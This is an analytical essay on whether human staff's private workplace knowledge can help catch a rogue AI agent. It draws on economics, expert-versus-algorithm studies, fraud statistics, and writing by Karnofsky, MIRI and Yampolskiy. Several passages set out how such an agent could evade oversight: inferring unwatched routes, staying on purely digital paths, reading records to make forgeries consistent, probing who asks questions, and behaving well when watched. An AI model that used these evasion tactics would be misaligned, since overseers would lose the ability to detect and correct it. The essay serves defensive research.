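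In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could just as well decentralize power. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local café follows a manual. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could get forecasting and stock control that once required a large company, and might no longer need the franchise. Goldfarb also expects the technology to spread quickly, noting that 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this possibility, but they expect control to become centralized where the parts of a business depend heavily on each other.

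Goldfarb's reply offers only limited support for a lasting human advantage in detection. The two sides disagree about who will end up in charge, but both expect tacit knowledge to move from people into software. If Goldfarb is right, the restaurant owner stays on the premises with the authority to stop an order, which helps. But the owner's AI agent would also have much of headquarters' knowledge, making it better at producing orders that look normal.

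### What this would mean for catching a rogue AI

None of these economists discusses detection, so applying their models to rogue AI is an inference. When, to run more efficiently, a firm records what its staff know, both its AI defenders and a rogue AI with the same access can use the record.

Recording what staff know can make a rogue AI easier or harder to catch, depending on whether the AI can read the record. Suppose the AI forges 100 invoices, and 30 of them contradict something a colleague knows but nobody has recorded. If staff notice and report a third of these contradictions, they catch 10 forgeries. Now suppose the firm records the facts that 15 of the 30 contradict. If only the defenders can read the record, they catch those 15 and staff catch 5 of the other 15, so the total doubles to 20. If the AI can read it too, it rewrites those 15 invoices to agree with the record. The defenders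 then catch none and staff still catch 5 of the other 15, so the total falls from 10 to 5. The example assumes that whoever reads the record uses it perfectly, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on that.

The obvious remedy is to let the defenders read more than the working agents can, but firms have an economic reason not to do this. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, headquarters gains from local knowledge by using it to direct the cafés. A firm that pays to record what its buyers know will therefore want to give that record to the agent that does the buying. If only the defenders could read it, the firm would lose the gain that justified the expense.

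By the same reasoning, firms will probably be slow to record knowledge that rarely saves them money. Knowing which suppliers are out of favor saves money, but in an ordinary week firms save nothing by knowing that the server room fans were loud on Sunday, so they won't pay to record it unless doing so is almost free.

Central ownership may also lead staff to know less about where they work. If the multiplier in the café example were 1.3 instead of 1.8, central ownership would cut the manager's reward for learning about the neighbourhood from £16 to £13, and the firm might still choose it because of what headquarters contributes. At 1.8 the reward rises, so in this model central ownership does not always reduce the incentive to learn.

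People also give an AI knowledge when they check its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts turn their experience into the training data for their own replacements. If someone rejects an agent's order and explains that the building is closing in spring, the agent learns about the closure. To keep that fact from the agent, the firm would have to send the explanation somewhere the agent couldn't read it.

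### Learning a skill once and recording facts every day

The economists' case is strongest for skills. The payroll clerk's judgement changes slowly, so a firm that captured it this year could copy it at almost no cost and use it for a long time, even after the clerk retired. Facts about the workplace soon go out of date, so a central record of them also has what Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, calls problems of "reaction time".

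Catalini and colleagues expect AI to overcome this problem too. Retrieval lets a model look up information newer than its training data, and continual learning would let it retain what it finds. Both require a person or system to first record the new fact where the model can reach it, which takes time. If 40 facts that could expose a forgery arise each working day and reach the record two days later, about 80 are missing from it at any moment. If the delay falls to one hour of an eight-hour day, about five are missing. Faster recording therefore greatly reduces the human advantage but doesn't eliminate it. The five missing facts would help expose a forged invoice only if at least one of them concerned that invoice.

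Staff also have to keep cooperating. *Hivemind* (2026), a design for sharing tacit knowledge through AI that its developers have tested only as a prototype, compares a federated system with a central server that holds what AI has captured from every employee. Agents could query the central server even when the employee who knew the answer had gone home. But writing things down for a central store takes effort, and how much that effort deters people depends on trust. A firm needs a clerk's help for a limited time to teach a model about timesheets, but it needs that help every day to keep up with what the clerk hears in the corridor, unless it records the conversations there.

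## The case that a rogue AI can work around what people know

If a firm never recorded what its staff say in the corridor, a rogue AI would not learn it, but the AI might still succeed. The agent that forged the IT supplier's invoice failed because its plan involved one of the two people who knew about the quarrel. It could have chosen a plan that involved neither of them without ever learning what the director said in the car park. On this view, private information exists and may continue to exist, but an adversary can work around it without knowing it.

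### Ten routes, two of them watched

A simple inspection game shows how much the chance of detection depends on what the AI knows. A rogue AI can reach its goal by any of ten routes, such as different suppliers, accounts or delivery sites. On two of them, someone knows a private fact that would expose the AI. The game assumes that these people always notice and report it. An AI that doesn't know which routes these are picks at random, so they detect it 20% of the time, but they never detect an AI that knows which two to avoid.

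Most real cases lie somewhere between. Say the AI has a clue about each route, perhaps how often staff there have queried past orders, and the clue is right 70% of the time. On average, the clue marks these as unwatched:

- 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 of the watched routes
- 8 × 0.7 = 5.6 of the unwatched routes

If the AI picks one of the marked routes at random, its chance of landing on a watched one is about 0.6 / (0.6 + 5.6), or roughly 10%. (Allowing for variation in the number of marked routes between games gives 9.1%.) A mediocre clue therefore halves the risk, and a clue that is right 90% of the time cuts it to about 2.5%. The AI does this without learning anyone's secret, using only a rough idea of where people with secrets tend to be.

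Still, a 10% chance of being caught is a real risk for the AI, and the total risk grows with each act as long as the watched routes keep changing. If they don't change, an AI that has used a route once without being caught can keep using it.

### What a clever reader could infer

The AI's clues would be far better than 70% if Eliezer Yudkowsky is right about how much a capable mind can infer from little data. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues against building AI more capable than people, illustrated this view in a 2008 short story. In the story, stars begin to brighten and dim, sending Earth one bit of data a second. The first message is about half a megabyte. A human civilisation full of Einsteins studies it and later messages for decades, working out the physics of the senders' world and eventually the senders' psychology. The humans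 then outwit the senders before they suspect anything. The humans represent an AI, and the slow-witted senders represent the people who built it.

Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. In a long reply, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, points out that two apples dropped side by side do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than its neighbour pulls. The apples appear to fall at the same rate without moving towards each other, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish needed purpose-built equipment to measure such a force. However great the intelligence, titotal concludes, it needs observations suited to the question, though a real AI would have far more to go on than three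 frames.

Yudkowsky accepts a limit of this kind. In the story, a bit of data reveals nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. The disagreement is therefore about how often a private fact leaves no trace, and in an office that may be rare. A director about to drop a supplier may have been answering its emails more curtly for weeks. The agent could not learn from those emails what the director said in the car park, but it might infer that it should forge a different supplier's invoice, which is all it needs to know. Researchers can measure how well models infer such things from digital traces, but the inspection game shows that even modest success would help the agent a lot.

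### Plans that do not need the missing facts

Some facts can't be inferred because nobody knows them yet, not even the people who will later act on them. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues from chaos theory that tiny uncertainties can grow until a system's motion is unpredictable, however intelligent the predictor. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. At that rate, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre would exceed the size of the table within ten hits. Whether a particular worker passes the loading door at ten past three may be unpredictable in much the same way.

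Limits on prediction protect people less than they seem to. A burglar who cannot tell when the neighbours will look out can try the side of the house that their windows don't face. Similarly, a commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a capable system would produce plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". The same commenter conceded that nobody could forecast a specific person's exact thoughts and behaviour days ahead, but thought it a crazy thing to expect anyway. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* adds that the existence of limits to prediction does not show that humans are anywhere near them.

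Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, describes avoidance on a much larger scale. The post assumes AI systems that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, but not superintelligence. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies for a year, and asks whether they could overthrow humanity if they all wanted to. In his scenario, they would mostly behave themselves for a long time, since an isolated attack would fail. They would need somewhere to run that people could not easily shut down, and Karnofsky thinks human allies could provide it on property they officially owned. The AIs could also stay on a company's own servers while everything the company could see suggested that they were working hard for it.

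In this scenario, what people know about their surroundings is accurate but doesn't help them detect the AI. The neighbours know, correctly, that a business has rented the building. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, including scattered incidents of AI systems caught misbehaving, but doubts they would be enough, because revolts can go from quiet to open fighting quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning. Karnofsky leaves open how likely any of this is. The scenario assumes that AI systems have a motive to revolt and that they coordinate. Without coordination, a single agent in a single firm has far fewer places to hide.

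### Faster than a walk down the corridor

The accounts assistant caught the forged invoice by asking the director, which took time. MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of the institute's position, suggests picturing a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people do. If the assistant needed ten minutes to find the director, such a system would have the equivalent of 69 days to think about what to do next.

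MIRI acknowledges that thinking faster does not speed up everything else by the same amount. A car that goes a hundred times faster does not let anyone finish their shopping a hundred times sooner, because traffic and queues take as long as before. MIRI argues that a fast thinker can still plan around slow steps, much as designers of space probes use simulations to avoid expensive tests. But the servers in the warehouse would still have to travel by lorry and sit on six pallets until somebody moved them. Human observers are least able to keep up when every step happens inside a computer. A built-in delay would give the assistant time to ask about a payment, but it would also hold up every legitimate one.

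MIRI also expects a superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively, and to prepare many attempts at once, only one of which has to work. In the inspection game, making more attempts raises the AI's risk of being caught. If people have a 10% chance of detecting each of ten independent attempts, they have a 65% chance of detecting at least one. Whether detection prevents harm depends on how people respond. One detection is enough if a firm then shuts down the agent and all its copies. But MIRI is considering the whole world, where one cautious developer may stop after a scare while its competitors continue.

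Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the same case at book length. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they compare humanity to someone playing the chess program Stockfish, who can be sure of losing without knowing which moves Stockfish will make. The book includes a story of how an AI might win, but its online *Resources for Part II* describe the story as one possibility among many and the outcome as more predictable than the path. That makes the claim hard to test against any given group of observers, because nobody can check whether they would notice a path that hasn't been specified. The chess comparison also favors the AI because both players can see the whole board, although programs have beaten top professionals at poker too, without seeing their opponents' cards.

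### What "unmonitorable" means

In *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the most general claim, that neither people nor other AIs can reliably monitor advanced AI. If that were true in the everyday sense of "monitor", it would be pointless for human overseers or AI defenders to try.

The paper's definition is narrower. For an AI system *A* with possible inputs *I* and potential advanced capabilities *U*, monitorability is the ability to predict accurately, for any input, which capabilities will appear:

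*M*(*A*): *I* → *P*(*U*)

Here *P*(*U*) is the set of all combinations of those capabilities. Twenty capabilities allow about a million combinations, which is one reason Yampolskiy thinks prediction is hopeless. But the warehouse worker only had to notice something odd after it had happened, not predict what the purchasing agent might become able to do. An unpredictable system can still leave visible evidence, such as pallets by a door.

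Much of the paper explains why monitoring is difficult, sometimes by analogy, such as a comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. It also cites a proof that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a model so that no efficient test will find it. This is a serious problem for anyone inspecting the model, but it doesn't affect whether a bystander can notice what the model does. Yampolskiy also suggests partial remedies, including complete logs of a system's history and having AI systems check one another.

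Two of the paper's arguments also apply to human witnesses. People react too slowly to stop some of what an AI can do, and an AI may behave differently when it recognises that it is being monitored. Yampolskiy quotes other researchers on Volkswagen, which programmed engines to cut their emissions only under test conditions. An AI could similarly behave well wherever it expects someone to look.

### Observers nobody has listed

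Volkswagen's cheating software worked because official emissions tests follow a fixed pattern that a car can recognise. Engineers exposed it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. A warehouse worker is even harder to recognise as an inspector, because the worker doesn't know there is anything to inspect. An AI that got into the right files could find the security team's rota and the positions of the cameras. But no file lists the people who would find a delivery odd, and the worker would not have found it odd before the site manager's remark over lunch.

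This uncertainty might stop an AI from acting at all. If the AI gains *G* from success and loses *L* from detection, acting has a positive expected value only while the chance of detection is below *G* / (*G* + *L*). An AI that knows nothing about the coverage faces a 20% risk, so it should hold back if the loss would be more than four times the gain. With the 70% clue, it should risk a loss of up to about nine times the gain. Even weak information about who might be watching therefore greatly weakens the deterrent, and complete information removes it.

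Deterrence also requires an adversary with something to lose. An AI that its developer will replace next month anyway may lose very little by being shut down early. Other AIs may wait, as those in Karnofsky's scenario do, and do nothing in the meantime that would look odd to anyone. The delay is valuable if people use it to improve their defences, but they may mistake it for evidence that the system is safe.

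The AI also doesn't have to identify individual observers. It may be enough to use the common knowledge that people see deliveries but rarely see transfers between two databases. It could also do something odd but harmless, see who asks about it, and adjust, much as some AI agents reacted to a wiki moderator in 2026. Each test gives people another odd event to remember, but if they get a plausible explanation, staff may also learn to stop asking.

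### With and without people in the way

Acting in the physical world usually involves people, at least until robots can do most of the work. According to the AI Frontiers summary, Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to act at first through people it has persuaded, paid or blackmailed. Their real-life example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, which asked for money to hire a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency through donations from its audience. It asked in public, so the example shows that people will give money to an AI, but it isn't evidence that an AI can raise money secretly.

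Anyone who helps a rogue AI could also expose it. If a scheme needs 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it to someone who takes the report seriously, the chance that at least one does is 88%. But 10% may be too high for many helpers. A driver who delivers servers to a rented building sees an ordinary job, and the landlord sees an ordinary tenant. Someone who has taken a bribe or is being blackmailed has a reason to say nothing. The helpers most likely to expose the scheme are those who know enough to be suspicious and have no reason to keep quiet, so a careful AI would try to use few of them.

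An adversary that acts only in digital systems needs no helpers. In the inspection game, suppose that four of the ten routes run entirely inside computers and that both watched routes are among the other six. People see the AI a third of the time if it has to use one of those six, but never if it can use the other four. To avoid being seen, it only needs to know which routes are purely digital. Private information about the building, the director or the supplier doesn't help people see it on those routes. Only the AI defenders can then detect the AI before the harm is done, so the joint miss rate equals their own miss rate, including correlated misses.

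People may still find out afterwards, when a customer's money has gone or a website's owner notices that the server is slow. To find out sooner, a firm would have to bring a person back into the process, for example by requiring a named manager to confirm every new computing contract in person. But the AI could read that rule too, and look for a way to get computing power without a new contract.

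## Whether experts add information that a model lacks

Hospitals and courts keep records good enough to test whether people have information that an algorithm lacks. Comparing their overall accuracy can't answer that question. A payroll clerk who judges 70% of timesheets correctly, against a model's 85%, may still know who was off sick last week, which the model has no record of, but make enough ordinary mistakes to score lower overall.

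The usual example of information that a model lacks is a broken leg. A formula may predict very well who will go to the cinema next week, but anyone who knows that a particular person has a broken leg will predict better in that one case. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) takes the term from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who is better known for arguing in 1954 that simple formulas often predict better than experts. Decades of studies have supported this claim. For oversight, it matters how common such cases are and whether the people who know about them use that knowledge well.

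### Swapping decisions between identical patients

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test for such knowledge. Let *X* be everything the algorithm receives as input, *Ŷ* the expert's decision and *Y* what actually happened. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is

*Y* ⊥ *Ŷ* | *X*

This means that once *X* is known, the expert's decision does not help predict the outcome. Rejecting the hypothesis requires information from outside *X*, because even the most skilled reader of *X* cannot distinguish two cases with the same *X*.

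Suppose two patients, Anna and Ben, come to an emergency room with identical values for every input to a model. The doctor admits Anna, who turns out to need an urgent procedure, and sends home Ben, who recovers on his own. Both decisions were right, and swapping them would have made both wrong. A doctor with no information beyond the inputs would have had to guess which patient to admit, and would have been right half the time. One correct pair is therefore weak evidence that the doctor had more information, but the chance of guessing ten such pairs correctly in a row is only 1 in 1,024.

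To run the test on many patients, a computer swaps the two decisions in each pair with a probability of one half, then counts the errors across all pairs. It repeats this, say, 1,000 times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the shuffled versions, luck is a poor explanation for the experts' accuracy.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine inputs such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days.

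Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions between the two patients would have caused more errors in 42 pairs and fewer in 2. In the other 956, a swap would have left the number of errors unchanged, because the doctors had made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome. If a swap were as likely to help as to hurt, the chance of it hurting in at least 42 of 44 pairs would be about six in 100 billion, so the doctors were almost certainly using something that the score leaves out. They may have considered whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. This is not among the score's nine inputs and may not be in the patient's record, but a doctor can ask.

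### Better informed and less accurate

The same doctors were less accurate overall than most simple rules that admit everyone above a given score:

| Who decides | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
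| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Much of the difference comes from the doctors' caution. Of every 1,000 patients, about 420 needed admission. The doctors sent home about 4 of those and kept about 440 people who could have left. The most accurate rule kept about 90 people needlessly, but it sent home about 113 who needed care. The accuracy figure gives equal weight to an unnecessary night in hospital and a missed haemorrhage, but any doctor would consider the missed haemorrhage worse.

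Caution doesn't fully explain the doctors' lower accuracy, because admitting patients with a score above 1 was almost as safe as the doctors' decisions and more accurate. Experts' judgments can also be imprecise. In a simple model that Alur and colleagues use, the outcome depends on *X* and on a private fact *U*. The algorithm has the exact value of *X* but no information about *U*. The expert observes both, but registers only whether each is high or low, and adds some random error. The algorithm can then predict better on average even though only the expert has information about *U*.

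The 44 telling pairs include only 88 of the 2,000 patients. This probably understates what the doctors knew, since a doctor who admits nearly everyone has few chances to show any knowledge. Although the test is good at establishing that private information exists, it measures the amount poorly.

The result is also limited to nine inputs. It holds for any algorithm that uses only those nine, but not for a current language model that reads the whole record, including medication lists, nurses' notes and perhaps a transcript of the consultation. That record would often mention the blood thinners. Repeating the test on such a model would require patients with identical full records, and there are hardly any. Even when matched on only nine inputs, a random sample of 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 groups, most with only a handful of members.

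One way round this is to let *X* be the model's own prediction. A firm could take pairs of purchase orders that an AI defender gave the same suspicion score, and check whether staff had queried the one that later proved bad. This is practical with a model of any size, but it loses the test's main attraction. A pass would no longer show that staff have private information, because they could also pass by reading the same record better than the model did.

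### Asking people where the models agree

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) turns the test into a method for combining expert judgement with models. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all those a hospital could realistically run, and sorts the cases into groups within which none of these models can predict the outcome any further. Formally, the covariance between any model's predictions and the outcomes must be no larger than a small number *α* within each group. The method then predicts the outcome within each group from the expert's judgement alone. Where that judgement is uninformative, its fitted weight is zero, so using it does not make the predictions worse.

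They prove that, compared with the best model in the class, this lowers the average squared error within a group by at least

4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α*

Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease, the models cannot distinguish the sick from the healthy, and a doctor is right about 70% of the patients in each half. The covariance is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10, so if *α* is negligible, the squared error falls by 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21. A doctor who is right 60% of the time lowers the error by only 0.01.

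In one experiment, eight leading image models and three radiologists looked for collapsed lungs in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the models. But all eight models reported a collapse in the same 148 patients, and the radiologists' answers helped show which of those patients actually had one, which the models' identical answers could not do. Alur and colleagues argue that human opinions are especially valuable where algorithms make the same mistakes. If so, that is another reason not to send people only the cases that AI defenders find hard.

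The gain looks smaller when counted in patients. The published rates correspond to 106 patients in that group who had a collapsed lung and 42 who did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but also wrongly cleared 17 of the 106, for a net gain of one correct answer. Another cleared 20 correctly and 29 wrongly. The radiologists added information, but letting them overrule the models would hardly have helped. They also saw only the same X-rays as the models, so they contributed a different judgement of the same data, which a better image model might also supply.

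*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) returned to the emergency-room patients, and the method gave a similarly modest result. This time the paper compared the doctors with a large class of simple decision trees, which sorted the patients into seven groups. The doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within groups, but adding them lowered the squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362. With 724 test patients, that difference is too small to rule out chance.

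Using the doctors selectively was more promising. A rule that left them to decide in one of the seven groups automated 86% of decisions. It reduced needless admissions from 77.0% to 53.6% of the patients who could have gone home. But it admitted only 97.4% of those who needed care, below the 99% minimum in clinical guidelines. An overseer of AI agents would face a similar trade-off between workload and missed cases.

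### When a well-chosen fact is worth having

In conversation a doctor learns fewer facts than an algorithm reads, but can pursue the ones that matter for a particular patient. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, ask how much this is worth. They define the value of context as the most that a small, ideally chosen set of extra facts could improve the result:

*v* = max *U*(*H*) − *U*(∅)

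Here *H* is any set of extra facts small enough for the doctor to take in. *U*(*H*) is how well the patient fares if the doctor knows those facts, and *U*(∅) is how well the patient fares if the doctor has only the standard information.

Their main theorem covers a patient who has no idea in advance which of the extra facts matter or in which direction. As the number of possible facts grows, the expected value of context shrinks to zero. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no facts, and each of the roughly one million combinations has its own unrelated level of severity. A doctor who learns two facts must still average over 262,144 combinations, and the average is almost the same whichever two facts they are. Even the best of the 190 pairs would typically move the estimate by less than 1% of the usual spread between patients.

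A patient who wants an accurate diagnosis should therefore prefer the evaluator with more facts. Under mild conditions, an algorithm that sees 90% of the facts beats a doctor who sees the best-chosen 10% when there are at least 14 facts. With 14 facts, the algorithm sees 12 fixed ones and the doctor sees a single well-chosen one.

The exceptions matter more for detection than the theorem does. Context keeps its value if only a few facts are relevant and the conversation can cover them all, or if someone knows beforehand what a fact implies. Iakovlev and Liang's example is a patient with a possible thyroid condition who lived near Chernobyl in 1986 and knows that this raises the risk. The operations director's remark in the car park is a fact of that kind, because the accounts assistant understands at once what it implies about an invoice from the supplier. A warm server room on a Sunday is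 less clear, because a building may have dozens of such oddities, and most of them will have nothing to do with the AI agent.

Iakovlev and Liang's result is a reason to doubt that, among all the things people know, something is bound to be relevant. It doesn't show that private information is worthless, because they leave out the possibility that a person can learn something the algorithm has no access to.

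### Most judges who overrule the algorithm do worse

People who have extra information don't always use it well. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city, who handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could overrule it for any reason and did so in 18% of cases.

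A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. This comparison depended on what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody can observe. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, the researchers could estimate this by extrapolating from judges who released almost everyone whose scores fell in a given range.

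About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to overrule at random. Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm alone. The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm.

The better and worse judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The two groups did not differ in years of experience, but the better judges were much less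 likely to have worked in law enforcement.

These findings are discouraging for anyone who plans to rely on the suspicions of untrained staff. The judges had a clear legal objective and averaged about 600 cases each in the data, but the estimates were still generally too imprecise to identify reliably which judges were good. A firm trying to learn whose hunches about an AI agent to trust would have far less evidence.

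The study is weaker evidence about whether private information is unavailable to an AI, because "private" here means that the algorithm did not use it. Before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes, the judges had generally decided from a written report that a language model could also read. The report described the charges, any homelessness and signs of mental illness.

### Combining people with AI, including language models

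The bail result fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, using standard deviations to combine experiments that scored performance differently. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

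People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In a bird-identification experiment with the same design and an equally accurate AI, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Showing people the AI's confidence or its explanations made no significant difference.

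In more than 95% of these systems, the person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision, so people could undo correct answers. An overseer who can raise an alarm but not cancel one can add false alarms but cannot turn an AI defender's catch into a miss. Campagner and colleagues use the term "diagnostic alertness" for this rule, under which a warning from either the person or the AI is enough. The rule does not remove the risk of what they call a dominance trap, which they found in seven clinical case studies, where people correct a strong AI less because it is so often right. Staff who have watched an AI defender succeed for a year may stop looking for what it misses.

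Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled predate capable language models, and newer tests give mixed results. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because people and models made different errors. Byun and Wilder cite earlier work in which human and AI predictions each contained information that the other lacked.

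The closest test to AI oversight was less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, on questions of knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and deception. The model scored 68.9% and a majority vote of the participants scored 49.9%. Using each side's stated confidence to choose between their answers raised the score only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so choosing perfectly would have raised it to about 78%. The confidence method achieved very little of that gain because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

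Participants beat the model on only one of the eight question sets compared, a 60-item deception set, where they got one more item right. On SHADE-Arena, which concerns covert harmful behaviour by AI agents, they scored 42.2% and the model scored 57.8%. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped participants mainly when one of those answers was right. When the model was wrong, the improvement was not statistically significant.

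In both the diagnosis study and the one by Xu and colleagues, people and models judged the same material, so neither tests private information. People may also write down some of what only they know. *ComplLLM* (2026) describes a way to train language models to search documents for useful signals that existing decisions have missed. If a doctor types the answer about blood thinners into the notes, a model trained this way could learn to use it.

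### From patients to purchase orders

The swap test worked in the emergency room partly because bad outcomes were common there. Suppose one purchase order in 1,000 is rogue, and staff query 20% of the rogue orders and 1% of the ordinary ones. These staff would be valuable observers, but the test would need many orders to show it. A pair of similar orders is informative only if exactly one is rogue and staff queried exactly one. That happens about once in 2,430 pairs, compared with about once in 23 in the hospitals. Collecting ten informative pairs would take nearly 49,000 orders, and by then the agent would have placed about 49 rogue ones.

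The firm would also have to find out which orders were rogue. Hospitals usually learn when a patient they sent home comes back, but an undetected rogue order stays in the firm's records as an ordinary one. The worker who rightly queried it is then recorded as having raised a false alarm. The better the AI is at hiding, the more the records will underrate the workers who are best at spotting its rogue orders.

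A rogue AI can choose its orders to get past staff, whereas patients don't choose their symptoms to get past a doctor. The combination method assumes that the pattern of cases stays the same over time, and an adversary has good reason to change it. In one respect, though, an adversary makes outside information more valuable. If the AI makes its orders look exactly like legitimate ones in the log, only someone with information from outside the log can tell them apart, which is the situation the swap test is meant to detect.

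Doctors who treat bleeding patients have also trained for years and seen many such cases, while hardly any warehouse workers have knowingly dealt with a rogue AI. The accounts assistant needed no such experience to see that an invoice from a dropped supplier was wrong. But a worker who notices that this month's deliveries feel different has no earlier cases of rogue AI to compare them with, and may reasonably conclude that the firm has changed its plans.

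## How well local observers have caught hidden human adversaries

Rogue AI is new, so the longest record of ordinary people catching hidden adversaries is of human ones, such as embezzlers, terrorists, spies and confidence tricksters. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, think human insiders and rogue AI are similar enough to compare. They define a human insider as someone who betrays an organisation's trust by acting in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition applies equally well to an AI system. Few cases of AI insiders had been found when they wrote, which did not surprise them, because nobody was actively looking.

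In one respect, a dishonest employee is harder for human overseers to catch than an AI agent, because the employee eats lunch with coworkers and already knows much of what they know.

### Frauds that somebody reported

Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of them, internal audits 15% and managers' reviews 13%. No other method, including automated transaction monitoring, exposed more than 5%. Tips have exposed more cases than any other method in all 14 editions since 1996.

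Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Many of these people must have been contradicting the records, because the fraudsters tried to conceal the fraud in all but 11% of cases. They forged paper documents in 39% of cases and created false electronic ones in 28%. A supplier knows whether it sent an invoice, whatever the buyer's accounts show, and this would still be true if an AI agent had forged the invoice.

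Tips exposed 43% of discovered frauds, but nobody knows how many frauds go undiscovered. If firms discover only half of them, tips expose 21.5% of the total. Tips also come late. Frauds exposed by a tip had typically been running for 12 months, compared with seven months for those caught by automated monitoring. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report typically discovered a fraud after 11 months, and those without one after 17. Firms that set up hotlines probably do other things better too, so the hotline may explain only part of the difference.

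ACFE's data also suggest roughly how much knowing the workplace helps an adversary. Fraudsters in their first year with an employer caused a median loss of $50,000, while those with more than ten years there caused a median loss of $200,000. Long-serving staff tend to hold more senior posts and have access to more money, which must explain some of the difference. But the pattern fits the idea that an AI agent could do more damage before anyone noticed if it had learned how a firm really runs.

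Some of the signs that give human fraudsters away have no counterpart in software. Investigators recorded at least one behavioural warning sign in 84% of fraudsters, such as living beyond their means. They recorded these signs after the event, when an expensive car looks more suspicious than it did at the time. Other signs include going through a divorce and refusing to take holidays in case a stand-in looks at the books. A rogue AI would show none of these, so colleagues who are good at reading them would have to rely on how the AI's actions affect deliveries, payments and other people.

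### Plotters who told the wrong person

Terrorists hide from a whole society instead of one employer. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2010) studied 86 publicly known plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, all of which aimed to kill people or wreck critical infrastructure. The authorities foiled 68 of them. In 55 of the 68 (81%), the first clue came from law enforcement or the public. Federal law enforcement supplied 20, state and local police 15, and members of the public who came forward unprompted 20. Intelligence agencies supplied the remaining 13, though they probably had other successes that they kept secret.

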